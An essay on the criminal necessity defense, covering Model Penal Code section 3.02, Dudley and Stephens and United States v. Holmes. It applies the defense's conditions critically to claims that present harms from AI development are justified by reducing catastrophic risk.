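# The necessity defense and the choice between present AI harms and catastrophe

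## What the necessity defense is and why it is compared with AI risk

The necessity defense is a defendant's claim that breaking the law was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. It began in the common law, the rules that English and American judges built up case by case. Many American states have since written it into choice-of-evils statutes, often modelled on section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute published the code in 1962 as a template for criminal law that states may adopt, change or ignore.

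The defense resembles a common argument about artificial intelligence, that it is acceptable for some people to suffer harm now if this makes a catastrophe less likely. Courts have long heard similar arguments in cases about fires, shipwrecks and prison escapes, and have set conditions for accepting them.

### The elements of the defense

A fire is moving toward a town, and a resident pulls down a neighbor's empty house to make a gap the flames cannot cross. Wrecking someone else's house is ordinarily a crime, but hardly anyone would want the resident convicted. Lawyers often use this example. A comment to Guam's statute, in the Guam Code Annotated's *Necessity Defined and Allowed*, approves of destroying one person's property to keep a fire out of a crowded community. In *People v. Craig* (1991), New York's highest court cited similar cases from the commentary to the Model Penal Code: a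 traveler who takes refuge in a vacant cabin during a blizzard, and a crew that throws cargo overboard to save the ship.

The firebreak is an easy case for the necessity defense. The fire threatens real harm and is about to arrive, and no fire engine can get there in time. The gap will probably stop the fire, and a street of homes matters more than one empty house. The resident did not start the fire, and no legislature has considered firebreaks and forbidden them. If any one of these facts were different, the defense would be harder to make, and sometimes impossible.

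Jurisdictions divide the conditions differently. The Ninth Circuit's *5.8 Necessity (Legal Excuse)*, a model jury instruction for federal trials in the western United States, has four main parts: the defendant chose the lesser evil, reasonably acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected the act to prevent it, and had no reasonable legal alternative. The Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025) has six, including a requirement that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency. Both instructions require the defendant to prove that every element is more likely true than not. In the Ninth Circuit, a defendant cannot present the defense to the jury if the evidence, even on the most favorable reading, falls short on any element. Arguments about AI rely heavily on the size of the catastrophe. In court, a very large harm helps the defendant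 show that they chose the lesser evil, but it does not make up for a missing element.

Imminence is the requirement that the harm be about to happen. New York's statute (New York State Senate, *Justification; generally*) covers only an "emergency measure" against an imminent injury. The text of the Model Penal Code does not use the word "imminent", though the court in *People v. Craig* observed that the examples in its commentary are all emergencies with an immediate threat.

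The necessity defense fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative to breaking the law. The U.S. Supreme Court, in the prison escape case *United States v. Bailey* (1980), described this as the one principle that holds under any definition of the defense. It can defeat even sympathetic defendants. Ronald Morris believed that his girlfriend was having a miscarriage at home, and he rode there on his motorcycle so fast that a jury convicted him of reckless driving. In *People v. Morris*, Judge Yegan (1987) upheld the conviction because Morris could have phoned for an ambulance. Yegan added that a driver with the patient in the vehicle should be allowed to plead necessity, since nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code." The familiar example of speeding to a hospital therefore works only when the patient is in the vehicle.

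The act must also be likely to work, judged by what a reasonable person would have expected at the time. Defendants can plead necessity even if they were honestly and reasonably mistaken about the facts. In *Justification*, the legal scholar Thomas Morawetz gives the example of a passerby who tackles an actor during a rehearsal of *Julius Caesar*, believing the stage stabbing is real. The defense does not extend to mistaken values, even sincere ones. A captain who saves a cargo of valuable paintings and lets the passengers drown cannot claim necessity because he believed the paintings mattered more.

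States differ on how much greater the avoided harm must be. California's jury instruction requires only that the defendant's acts "did not create a greater danger than the one avoided," so equal dangers would satisfy the requirement as worded. In New York, the desirability of avoiding the injury must "clearly" outweigh the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent, which Morawetz reads as ruling out close cases.

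A defendant who was at fault in creating the danger can lose some or all of the defense's protection. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes and swerves into a shop window to avoid a pedestrian made the right choice at the last second, but is still liable for recklessly damaging the window. This condition matters for anyone who cites the dangers of a technology they are building.

The last condition, legislative exclusion, bars the defense where lawmakers have settled the choice between the harms. The U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) concerned a group that supplied marijuana to patients who, it argued, had no other relief from severe pain. Congress had allowed one exception to its marijuana ban, for government-approved research. The Court held that necessity cannot succeed when the legislature has made its own "determination of values,"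 and it refused to add a second exception. It also said it was an open question whether federal courts may ever recognize a necessity defense that no statute provides. Morawetz finds that courts also generally reject the defense when the ranking of the harms is politically or morally controversial.

The necessity defense traditionally covered only dangers from physical forces, such as storms and floods, which would have ruled out the comparison with AI. Most modern statutes also cover dangers that people create, which allowed prisoners who fled threatened assaults to rely on the defense.

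### Justification, excuse, duress and self-defense

Criminal lawyers sort defenses into justifications and excuses. A justification means the act was right, or at least permitted, in the circumstances. An excuse means the act was wrong but the person does not deserve blame or punishment for it. They generally class necessity as a justification.

Germany's criminal code separates justification from excuse. CJAD's *Necessity*, part of a University of Nottingham database of criminal laws, translates section 34, under which a person who averts an imminent danger by sacrificing a substantially lesser interest "does not act unlawfully." Under section 35, translated in CJAD's *Duress*, a person who acts unlawfully to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from a danger to life, limb or freedom "acts without guilt." This does not apply if the law could expect them to accept the danger,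 for instance because they had caused it. American usage is less consistent, and the Ninth Circuit puts "Legal Excuse" in the title of its necessity instruction.

Morawetz points out that people who help with a justified act share in the justification, while someone who helps an excused offender may still be guilty, because excuses are personal. Saying that present harms from AI are *justified* is therefore a larger claim than saying they are excused, because it means that the harm was acceptable and that others may assist with it. A developer who says only that competitors left no choice is offering something closer to an excuse, and even if people accepted it, the harm would still have been wrong.

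Duress is the standard example of an excuse. The U.S. Supreme Court has illustrated how it differs from necessity with the example of a man who destroys a dike. If he does it because someone has threatened to kill him, he acts under duress. If he does it to keep a flood away from more valuable property, he acts from necessity. Duress depends on pressure that a person of ordinary firmness could not resist, while necessity depends on the quality of the choice. Under California's guidance, a person under duress faces an immediate threat and has no chance to deliberate, whereas necessity leaves time to compare courses of action. Modern cases often blur the distinction between the two defenses.

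Self-defense, like necessity, is a justification, but the person harmed is normally the attacker. Section 32 of the German code, as given in CJAD's *Self-defence*, permits whatever action is necessary against an "imminent unlawful attack." A victim may kill several attackers to save one life. Morawetz observes that this is hard to describe as the lesser evil unless the attackers' lives count for less or the rule has wider benefits, such as deterring other attackers.

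In a necessity case, the harm usually falls on an innocent person, such as the neighbor with the empty house, who attacked nobody. This is a large part of why judges have been much warier of necessity when the harm is a death, at least since 1884, when an English court condemned two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, for killing a cabin boy to eat.

### The claim about AI

The argument about AI goes roughly as follows. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Some course of action would make this less likely but would also harm people now, who might be physically injured, have their computer systems broken into or lose property. The reduction in risk outweighs these harms, so they are justified.

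Lowering the chance of everyone's death by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation among the eight billion people alive, before counting anyone not yet born. Numbers like this can make the argument look overwhelming, but in this form it covers only some of the conditions that the firebreak met. It includes a threat, a claim that the action will help, and a comparison of harms. It leaves open whether the catastrophe is near, whether a lawful and less harmful course would work as well, whether the actor helped create the danger, and whether lawmakers have already decided the matter.

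The fullest version of this argument is hard to attribute to one person, but parts of it appear throughout the literature on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who coined the term, wrote in 2002 that humanity could not deal with such risks by trial and error. It would have to act firmly in advance and accept the moral and economic burdens of doing so. The law professor John Bliss quotes the passage in *Existential Advocacy* (2024), a study of lawyers and other advocates who work on these risks. The passage does not settle who should bear those burdens, which matters a great deal for necessity because people need a defense for imposing a burden on a stranger, but not for accepting one themselves.

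Bliss interviewed 53 people in and around this movement. They held that a catastrophe would be so grave that a non-negligible chance of it made prevention a priority. None claimed that the world was highly likely to end soon. Many scholars in the field rank AI first among the dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* is a central text, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in ten over the next century, while conceding that such figures are highly speculative. Someone can want to make extinction less likely through safety research and regulation without endorsing harm to people for the sake of prevention.

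The best-known criticism, which Bliss describes as common in the press and on social media, is that the existential risk movement distracts from current injustice and suffering, perhaps by design, and steers attention toward the techno-utopian fantasies of billionaire donors. The criticism sharpened in late 2022 with the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a major donor to the cause who was later convicted of fraud. Bliss replies that these reactions rest on a shallow and inaccurate picture of the community, but leaves open whether the critiques have merit. The reply seems fair, but it addresses only what the advocates are like, so critics can still ask where the money and attention went.

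The complaint about distraction is also weaker than the one that necessity raises, because neglecting one problem to work on another is different from causing an injury and calling it worthwhile. But necessity requires comparing harms, and people who have stopped looking closely at present harms are badly placed to judge how serious they are.

### Two users of the same argument

Developers and governments could use the necessity argument to defend harm they impose. A developer might say that releasing a flawed system, even if it injures people, is how people learn to control stronger future systems. A government might say it has to tolerate those injuries so that the most careful companies stay ahead.

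Protesters use the necessity defense to justify breaking the law to stop AI development. Stop AI, a group whose members blocked an entrance to OpenAI's offices in 2024, announced that it would use the defense, arguing that the company "is building something that could kill everyone." A San Francisco jury later convicted one of the group's organizers over a separate blockade, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026).

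The protester and the developer can both point to the same catastrophe while disagreeing about whether building AI makes it more or less likely. They also harm different people. The protester obstructs the company they believe is creating the danger, which makes the argument closer to self-defense. David Krueger, an AI researcher who spoke in support of the organizer before the trial, said that AI companies "have put a gun to all of our heads," according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). The developer's position is closer to that of the resident with the firebreak, because a faulty product mostly injures users and bystanders who threatened nobody.

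The known necessity pleas over AI come from protesters. No AI developer appears to have pleaded criminal necessity for harm its products caused, and the plea would be an odd choice, since it concedes that the defendant caused the harm intentionally. The comparison is therefore about reasoning and does not predict court cases. Morawetz suggests that many of the worries about necessity fall away if it is a rule for judges looking back at what someone did, rather than a guide for people deciding what to do. Developers and governments who invoke catastrophe prevention are mostly still deciding, so they would be using necessity as a guide.

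## The view that avoiding a greater evil justifies the lesser one, even killing

The most permissive view of necessity is that a person may do almost anything, including kill, if it is necessary to avoid a greater evil. The Model Penal Code takes this view in section 3.02, under the heading "Choice of Evils." American legislatures have mostly rejected or narrowed the section, though it remains central to academic writing about the defense. The argument that present AI harms are justified is most likely to succeed under this view.

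### Section 3.02 clause by clause

Subsection (1) first requires the actor to believe that the conduct is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to themselves or to someone else, so an act that does good by luck does not qualify. Lyons (2013), in *Slaughter of the Innocents*, repeats an example from the Code's official commentary, in which a pharmacist has no defense for dispensing a drug without a prescription because he did not know that the customer would die without it. Someone who thinks only that breaking the law might help also has no defense, because the drafters distinguished "necessary" conduct from conduct that is merely "conducive" to a good result.

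Clause (a) requires the harm that the actor is trying to avoid to be greater than the harm that the broken law is meant to prevent, and an equal harm is not enough. A sea captain may enter a closed port to save a crew member's life, but nobody may take a life to avoid financial ruin. The court makes this comparison, not the defendant, and the drafters left open whether the judge or the jury should do it.

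The drafters did not define "harm or evil" or explain how to weigh one against another. They expected courts to work this out in real cases, and they doubted that legislators would ever agree on how far good ends justify bad means. They thought a "defense of uncertain ambit" was better than none.

Clauses (b) and (c) are exclusions. Clause (b) makes the defense unavailable if the law already has an exception or defense "dealing with the specific situation involved." In 1999, a Hawaii court applied that state's copy of the clause and held that a defendant who could plead self-defense was not also entitled to a choice-of-evils instruction. Clause (c), the Code's version of legislative exclusion, applies only where the legislature's purpose to rule out the defense "plainly" appears, so a legislature's failure to consider the problem does not exclude the defense.

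Subsection (2) deals with defendants who were reckless or negligent in creating the danger or in judging that they had to act. They lose the defense only against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough to convict. The driver with bad brakes is therefore still liable for recklessly damaging the shop window.

*Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022) points out that the section drops the common law's imminence requirement. It also covers more than physical harm, so a defendant could in principle argue that they acted to prevent an economic loss to themselves or someone else.

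### One death against one hundred

Suppose a river is rising behind a dam. If the operator does nothing, the water will certainly drown a hundred people in the town below. If she opens a side gate, she will certainly save all of them but drown one farmer, whom nobody can reach in time. She opens the gate, and a prosecutor charges her with murder.

She meets the belief requirement because she opened the gate to save the town and knew that nothing else would work. If she had opened it to settle a quarrel with the farmer and only learned afterward that the town was in danger, she would have no defense, even though she would have saved the same hundred people.

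Under clause (a), the court compares a hundred deaths with one, so she easily meets the test. Saving two people would also be enough, since the harm avoided only has to be greater than the harm caused. Saving one person in the town would not be, even if that person were a gifted surgeon and the farmer a drunk, because the drafters took every life to have equal value.

Clause (b) would matter if the state had a floodgate statute with its own emergency rules, which the court would apply instead. Clause (c) would matter if the legislature had considered exactly this danger and decided that the gate must stay shut. She would then lose the defense no matter how many people lived in the town.

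Now suppose she had carelessly let the reservoir overfill the week before. She would still have a defense to a charge of knowingly killing someone, because carelessness is not enough for that charge, but she would have no defense to negligent homicide.

The example also suggests why the drafters might have left out an imminence requirement. If the operator learns on Monday that the dam will overflow on Friday, and the gate will jam on Tuesday, she has to open it on Monday. A court that required imminent danger would make her wait until she could no longer help. Tiffany and Anderson (1975), in *Legislating the Necessity Defense in Criminal Law*, make the same point with a case of self-defense. A jealous husband chains his wife's lover in a cellar and announces that he will kill him in a few months. They think it obvious that the prisoner may kill his captor at the first opportunity. On their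 account, timing matters because it is evidence of how probable the harm is and whether there are other ways to prevent it.

### The case for including homicide

The older law left killing out of the defense. The Code's drafters thought that doing the same would be "particularly unfortunate," because an act that takes a life "may promote the very value sought to be protected" by the law of homicide. In their example, which is close to the dam case, someone breaches a dike to keep a flood out of a town, and the water drowns the people on a farm. They would not exclude rape in advance either, though they admitted it was hard to foresee a case in which it avoided a greater evil. They left such questions to the courts.

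This argument is strong, at least when the outcomes are certain. A court that convicted the dam operator would hold that she should have let a hundred people drown, even though the law it applied is meant to keep people alive. The drafters acknowledged that some people think it wrong to kill one innocent person even to save many, but they believed most would accept a net saving of lives "if the choice among lives to be saved is not unfair." This fairness condition appears in the commentary but not in section 3.02 itself.

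Hawaii adopted a version of the section. The official commentary on Hawaii's version, published in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, also accepts that a person may take life to avoid "a far greater loss of life." It mentions a ship's crew who threw passengers out of an overloaded boat, and gives three reasons for the defense.

One argument is that the threat of punishment is useless against people who can save many others by killing one or a few, because they will probably do it whatever the law is, and that punishing them would go against widely held moral views. The prediction that they will kill is open to doubt. Glanville Williams, the legal scholar whose ideas shaped section 3.02, observed that starving sailors rarely kill and eat their companions, because they find the idea worse than death. Even if the prediction is right, the argument supports an excuse better than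 a justification, because it does not show that the killing was right.

The commentary's argument from equality better supports a justification. If every life has equal value, saving more lives than are lost is an improvement, whoever the people are. Most of the philosophical dispute is about this step.

The last reason is that the statute has safeguards. The danger must be imminent, and defendants who recklessly or negligently created it can lose the defense. This reason is stronger for Hawaii's statute than for the Model Penal Code, because Hawaii added the imminence requirement, which the Code lacks.

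The commentary also answers the worry that a rescue ship might appear just after the crew has thrown someone overboard. The law allows self-defense against an attacker with a raised knife, even though nobody can be certain the attacker will use it. The same reasoning would let people act on a high probability of disaster, though it gives much weaker support for acting on a low one.

### Lesser evils in moral philosophy

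Philosophers mostly discuss this question through the trolley problem, which Philippa Foot devised and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Many philosophers who deny that only consequences matter still think the bystander may turn the trolley. They hold that the person on the side track has a right not to be killed, but that preventing a much greater harm can justify overriding that right. They call this a lesser-evil justification.

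Helen Frowe argues that the bystander must turn the trolley. She holds that people must minimize harm to others when they can do so without violating anyone's rights and without unreasonable sacrifice. If turning the trolley is justified, it violates nobody's rights, and pulling a switch demands little of the bystander. Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, defends the more common view that turning it is allowed but not required. One way to support that view is to deny that the reasons for and against turning it can be weighed precisely. Someone torn between a well-paid career and a more fulfilling one may stay torn even if the first offers slightly more money. Similarly, adding a sixth person to the main track need not turn a permission into a duty. If Frowe is right, an AI developer who had a lesser-evil justification for harming people now would often be obliged to harm them.

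The law professor Larry Alexander, in *Lesser Evils* (2005), raised a different problem, in which someone chooses a lesser evil when an even smaller one was available. A review on Jotwell, a website where legal scholars discuss recent work, gives an example. A bystander can turn the trolley away from the five toward either one stranger or two people he despises, and he is willing to save the five only if he can kill the two. Alexander thought that such a choice could be justified. Hurd (2018), in *Alternative Lesser Evils*, argues that Alexander's solution and the other appealing ones are inadequate. The word "necessary" in section 3.02 seems to count against the bystander, since killing one person would have saved the same five.

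The main objection to this view is that adding up lives ignores who bears the loss. A hundred drownings are worse than one, but nobody suffers a hundred deaths. Each person in the town would lose one life, and so would the farmer, who gains nothing from the town's survival. The equal value of their lives does not by itself show that the larger group should be saved. The philosopher John Taurek argued that someone who can save only one of two groups would treat everyone equally by tossing a coin, because each person would have the same chance of being saved.

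Few people go as far as Taurek, and letting a coin toss decide whether a hundred people drown is very hard to defend. But the objection is powerful in other cases. In *Justification*, Morawetz imagines a healthy person whose organs would save eight dying patients. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost is higher than in the trolley problem, yet he finds it clear that necessity could not excuse or justify kidnapping and killing the donor. He suggests that people on a sinking boat are already in danger from nature, while the donor is not.

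The philosopher Frances Kamm (2024) discusses a similar contrast. It may be permissible to redirect a flood from a large city toward a small town, even if it would be wrong to stop the flood by killing the same number of people in some other way. The dike example in the Code's commentary involves redirecting a flood, so it is one of the easiest examples the drafters could have picked. Clause (a) does not distinguish the dike case from the organ case.

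A defender of the Code can reply that a court should consider more than the number of deaths. If surgeons could seize healthy people, everyone would be afraid to enter a hospital, and that fear is also an evil. This reply probably gives the right answer about the donor, but it makes the comparison much less like arithmetic. Alan Brudner, whose criticism Morawetz describes, objects that evils have no natural unit of measurement and that the Code's wording hides complicated judgments about harm, intention, motive and character.

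Robinson, Kussmaul and colleagues (2015), in *The American Criminal Code*, explain that people may use defensive force only against unlawful force, and that justified force is not unlawful. If the dam operator is justified, then, the farmer has no right to fight her for the controls. This goes much further than declining to punish her, because it requires him to let her drown him. The *Jotwell* review discusses Hosein's work on whether victims of a justified lesser evil should be entitled to fight back.

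### What legislatures did with section 3.02

The drafters' version of the defense had little success outside universities. Hoffheimer (2007), in *Codifying Necessity*, found that the federal government and most states had refused to enact any general necessity defense, and that the states that did enact one added significant restrictions. He concluded that the Code's version was "bad law almost everywhere," and blamed its failure on the drafters' utilitarian aims and on how badly they had underestimated opposition from judges and the public.

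Hoffheimer was writing about what legislatures had enacted. Later surveys seem to contradict him, but Robinson and colleagues included defenses that exist only in court decisions. They found that at least 45 of 52 jurisdictions (the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the federal government) recognized a lesser-evils defense as of September 2013. *General Rules*, another part of the 2022 textbook on criminal law, puts the number at 44. Most American courts will consider a plea of necessity, though they do not necessarily apply section 3.02.

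The details of the 2013 survey mostly support Hoffheimer. Twenty-eight jurisdictions required imminence, and twenty-seven denied the defense to a defendant who had caused the situation. The most common rule among those twenty-seven was that the defendant had to be "without fault," which is stricter than the Code's graded rule. Arizona excluded homicide and serious physical injury. On the survey's lists, only Nebraska and Pennsylvania appear to combine the Code's rule on fault with no imminence requirement and no special exceptions. The federal government was not among the 45. A national commission left the defense out of the new federal criminal code it proposed in 1971 because it thought that even the best wording was "a potential source of unwarranted difficulty in ordinary cases."

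New York and Hawaii both enacted the defense but changed it in different ways.

| | Model Penal Code | New York | Hawaii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of harms | The harm avoided is greater | Avoiding the injury clearly outweighs the harm the law is meant to prevent | The harm avoided is greater |
| Imminence | Not required | Required, and the act must be an emergency measure | Required |
| Necessity | The actor believes the act is necessary | The act is necessary | The actor believes the act is necessary, under a reasonable-person standard |
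| Fault in creating the danger | Bars the defense only for crimes of recklessness or negligence | Bars the defense | Same wording as the Code, but negligence may bar the defense for other crimes too |

The dam operator would probably still meet New York's "clearly outweigh" test with a hundred lives against one, but she might not with two against one. The New York State Senate's text also requires courts to compare the harms by "ordinary standards of intelligence and morality," which gives a judge an obvious reason to reject the organ case even though eight lives outnumber one. Before the defense can succeed, the judge must also decide whether the claimed facts, if true, would amount to a defense.

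New York does not let a defendant rely only on the argument that the law is immoral or unwise. According to the official comment, the defense should be unavailable to the mercy killer and to "the crusader" who objects to a law because it obstructs his cause. Tiffany and Anderson noted that New York requires the act to actually be necessary, so a defendant who reasonably but mistakenly thought it was would seem to lose. They could find no explanation for this requirement, and they preferred the Model Penal Code to the later attempts to improve on it.

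One of Tiffany and Anderson's examples shows how the narrower wording can work against a defendant. Colorado had adopted a statute modeled on New York's. A prisoner named Robertson testified that he had found a knife under his mattress and was caught on his way to get rid of it. He had not handed it to the guards because he feared that other prisoners would attack him for cooperating. The trial judge kept the defense from the jury, and in 1975 an appeals court agreed, because a general fear of retaliation was not definite or imminent enough. If Robertson was telling the truth, he had hurt nobody, so even a modest risk of being attacked should have outweighed what he did. Tiffany and Anderson suspected that the courts did not believe him.

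Hawaii's imminence requirement looks more sensible in a case from 2000. A man who had physically abused his wife claimed he was protecting her from marijuana, but he had already thrown the marijuana over the balcony, so any danger from it had passed.

Allowing the defense for homicide may matter less in practice than the drafters hoped. Robinson and colleagues presume that a jury weighing the interests in a murder case would usually refuse the defense even if no rule excluded it. Cohan observes in *Homicide by Necessity* (2006) that courts in real cases have rejected the conclusion philosophers often reach about hypothetical killings, partly because judges are uncomfortable putting numbers on lives.

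### What the view implies for AI

If this view is correct, no kind of present AI harm is ruled out in advance. Preventing a catastrophe could justify breaking into computer systems, destroying property, injuring people and even killing them. Whether an act is justified then depends almost entirely on how the harm it causes compares with the harm it is meant to prevent. One death is clearly a lesser harm than a hundred, and nearly any present harm looks small next to human extinction.

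Clause (a) supports a developer that accepts some injuries to stay ahead of a reckless competitor, but it equally supports a saboteur who destroys the developer's data center to prevent the same catastrophe. A larger catastrophe would not settle which of them is right about the facts.

The Code's leniency about mistakes makes this worse, because subsection (1) requires only a sincere belief that the act is necessary. Someone who killed a stranger in the sincere but reckless belief that this would prevent extinction could have a defense to intentional murder and face only a lesser charge based on recklessness. Most states avoid this result by requiring the belief to be reasonable. Anyone applying the Code's reasoning to AI should also require a reasonable belief, because experts disagree so much about how a catastrophe might happen and what would prevent it.

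The defense also depends on who counts as a potential victim. Arguments about extinction often rely on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but section 3.02 covers harm to the actor or to "another." In 2002, in the case of a man who had abused his pregnant girlfriend, a Hawaii appeals court held that an unborn child was not "another" under the state's version. The court was not considering future generations, but if an unborn child does not count, people who may be born in a thousand years are unlikely to. Most versions of the argument would still work if only people alive now counted, but versions that multiply a very small reduction in risk by a very large number of future people would not.

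A developer must also do more than show that causing some harm is better than doing nothing. A company deciding how to release a system has many choices, including a smaller release, a later one, or tests with paid volunteers. If one of these would bring the same safety benefit with fewer injuries, the extra injuries are not necessary, just as the bystander did not need to kill two people. Hawaii's argument about deterrence is also weaker here than on a sinking ship, because companies make these decisions over months, with legal advice, and the prospect of punishment can change what they decide.

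Many AI harms differ from all of these examples because nobody knows beforehand who will suffer them. Fried (2012), in *What does matter?*, criticizes philosophers for concentrating on trolley cases when nearly all harm outside crime comes from useful activities, such as driving and selling medicines, that put unidentified people at some risk. People who do these things do not normally plead necessity. Courts ask whether they took reasonable care, which involves weighing the activity's usefulness against its risk. The Code's drafters compared their balancing test to this one, but Lyons objects that negligence law does not use such a test for harm caused on purpose. A developer whose product carries an ordinary risk of accidents may therefore not need a necessity argument. It would need one if it knew that the product would injure people and released it anyway to prevent something worse.

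## The view that necessity never justifies killing an innocent person

English and American judges have mostly rejected the Model Penal Code's position on homicide. They have traditionally held that nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person to prevent a greater harm, however many lives the killing would save. "Innocent" here means only that the person is not attacking or threatening anyone. The best-known authority is the English case about two shipwrecked sailors and a cabin boy. For AI, the judges' reasons in that case matter more than the rule, because some of those reasons also apply to harms short of death.

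### The killing of Richard Parker

In July 1884 a wave wrecked the *Mignonette*, an English yacht bound for Australia, about 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. The captain, Thomas Dudley, escaped in a 13-foot lifeboat with two crewmen, Edwin Stephens and Edmund Brooks, and the 17-year-old cabin boy, Richard Parker. They had two one-pound tins of turnips and no fresh water. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which they had finished by the twelfth.

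The jury set out what happened next in a special verdict, a list of factual findings included in the High Court's *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*. On the eighteenth day, after seven days without food and five without water, Dudley and Stephens suggested sacrificing someone. Brooks disagreed, and nobody asked Parker. Dudley later proposed drawing lots, and Brooks refused again. Dudley and Stephens then talked about their families and decided it would be better to kill the boy. The next day Parker was lying in the bottom of the boat, too weak from hunger and seawater to resist. Dudley said a prayer, told Parker his time had come, and put a knife into his throat. The three men fed on the body for four days, until a passing ship rescued them.

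Most of the findings favored the defendants. The jury accepted that the men would probably have starved within those four days if they had not eaten Parker, that Parker would probably have died before them, and that killing someone offered the only appreciable chance of saving anyone. But it found "no greater necessity" for killing Parker than for killing any of the men. The jury left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder. According to Lyons, the trial judge, Baron Huddleston, had drafted the findings himself and steered the jury toward this unusual procedure because he wanted a more authoritative court to settle the law.

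The defense relied mainly on old legal writers who seemed to allow killing from necessity. Francis Bacon had written that if a shipwrecked man pushes another off a plank to save himself, the killing is justifiable. The defense also used a seventeenth-century story about seven English sailors, lost in the Caribbean, who drew lots and ate the loser. A colonial judge reportedly pardoned the survivors.

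Lord Coleridge, giving judgment for all five judges, replied that nearly all of these writers had meant self-defense. He quoted Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, who thought that a man whose attacker will spare him only if he kills a bystander "ought rather to die himself than kill an innocent." Bacon did approve of the killing on the plank, but he cited no authority. Coleridge conceded that Bacon might be right in some conceivable situations, but denied that English law let a man save himself by killing "an innocent and unoffending neighbour."

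The judges found Dudley and Stephens guilty of murder and sentenced them to death. The Crown commuted the sentence to six months in prison.

### Coleridge's reasons

Coleridge first denied that people always have a right, let alone a duty, to save their own lives. A captain may have to die for his crew, and a soldier for the civilians on a sinking ship. This is a good argument against killing to save oneself, but it doesn't apply to the dam operator who floods one farm to save a town, because she is in no danger.

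He next asked how anyone could measure the comparative value of lives: "Is it to be strength, or intellect, or what?" Dudley and Stephens had treated having families as a reason to save themselves. Coleridge's objection is decisive against ranking people by worth, but much weaker against comparing the number of lives saved and lost. A supporter of the Model Penal Code can reply that if every life counts the same, a court only has to count. Three men survived by killing one boy, and Coleridge never discussed those numbers.

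His third reason was that the principle would let the person "who is to profit by it" decide when killing is necessary. The same problem can arise when no one dies. If a company earns money from an AI system and decides that preventing a catastrophe justifies the injuries the system causes, it is also judging a necessity from which it profits. The company may be right, but its own opinion is poor evidence that it is.

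Coleridge also feared that necessity would become a "legal cloak for unbridled passion and atrocious crime." This danger is greater when courts cannot easily detect false claims. In a lifeboat, the only witnesses are the survivors. Claims about future AI are also hard to check, because nobody can observe the catastrophe that a harmful act supposedly prevented.

He also pointed out that the men killed Parker for only a chance of survival, and in doing so removed whatever chance Parker had. If a ship had come the next day, the killing would have been unnecessary, and if no ship had ever come, it would have been useless. It helped only because rescue came a few days later. Using present AI harms to prevent a catastrophe has the same weakness. A person who loses their savings has certainly lost them, but the catastrophe might never have happened, or might happen anyway.

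Another of the judges, Mr Justice Grove, sent Coleridge a further argument too late for the judgment, but the England and Wales High Court report includes it. If the men could kill Parker, then without a rescue two of the survivors could kill the third, and the stronger of the last two could kill the weaker. Three people would have died, each by a justified killing, to give the fourth a chance. The Code might well accept the first two killings, which save three people and two people respectively, but it would not accept the last, which takes one life to save one. A comparison that looks reasonable once can be repeated until the total harm is much harder to accept. A developer who accepts a few injuries from one AI model because catastrophe is still possible can give the same reason for accepting injuries from each later model.

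Coleridge limited the court's ruling to private killings, excluding "all the incidents of war" and killings that the state requires of soldiers. The case is therefore weak authority on what governments may do in an armed conflict over AI. But the exclusion does not cover a company that merely describes its competition with other companies as a race.

Coleridge did not claim that he would have behaved better. He wrote that judges often have "to lay down rules which we could not ourselves satisfy," and he left mercy to the Crown. The public was also sympathetic. The defendants got bail, which was almost unheard of in a capital case, and Parker's own brother shook hands with them at a hearing. The law professor Joshua Dressler, whom Lyons quotes, criticizes Coleridge for not distinguishing justification from excuse. Someone can think that the killing was wrong and also that men in that condition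 did not deserve to hang, and the outcome of the case was roughly consistent with that view.

### Sailors, passengers and drawing lots

An American court had tried a lifeboat killing four decades earlier, in *United States v. Holmes* (1842). In April 1841 the *William Brown*, carrying emigrants from Liverpool to Philadelphia, hit ice about 250 miles from Newfoundland. Thirty-one passengers went down with the ship. The first mate, eight other crew members and 33 passengers got into a longboat that leaked and sat dangerously low in the water.

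The next night the wind rose and the boat began to fill. The mate ordered the crew to lighten it, but not to separate husbands from wives or throw over any women. Frank Askin, a passenger, offered a sailor named Alexander Holmes five gold sovereigns to let him live until morning, when he would draw lots and "go over like a man" if he lost. Holmes said he did not want the money and put him overboard. After daybreak the crew found two more men hiding in the boat and threw them out. A ship picked up the survivors soon afterward. Sixteen passengers had died. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Associate Justice Henry Baldwin, United States v. Holmes (1842)*, the crew had not thrown out any of their own members.

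Holmes was the only crewman the authorities could find in Philadelphia. A grand jury would not indict him for murder, so prosecutors charged him with manslaughter. His lawyer argued that to judge him fairly, the court should hear the case in a sinking longboat at midnight, surrounded by ice.

Justice Henry Baldwin was less absolute than Coleridge. He told the jury that necessity could sometimes make it lawful to take a life. If two people who owe each other nothing fight over the only means of safety, neither commits a crime by winning. But a sailor has a duty to passengers. Baldwin compared the crew to the owners of stagecoaches and steamboats, who take the fare and control the journey, while the passenger has no duty except to submit. The boat had to keep enough sailors to handle it, but even in the emergency, any sailor beyond that number had no right to save himself by sacrificing a passenger.

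Baldwin thought that people in equal positions who have time to choose should draw lots, and that the others may use force if the loser resists. The defense objected that nobody can draw lots in a sinking boat in the dark, and that keeping families together was more humane than leaving the choice to luck. Baldwin answered that lots are required if the danger was foreseeable and there was time to draw them earlier. The mate had talked to the captain about casting lots that morning.

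The jury deliberated for about 16 hours, convicted Holmes and asked the court to be merciful. Baldwin sentenced him to six months of hard labor in solitary confinement and a $20 fine. President Tyler refused to pardon him, though the government later remitted the penalty.

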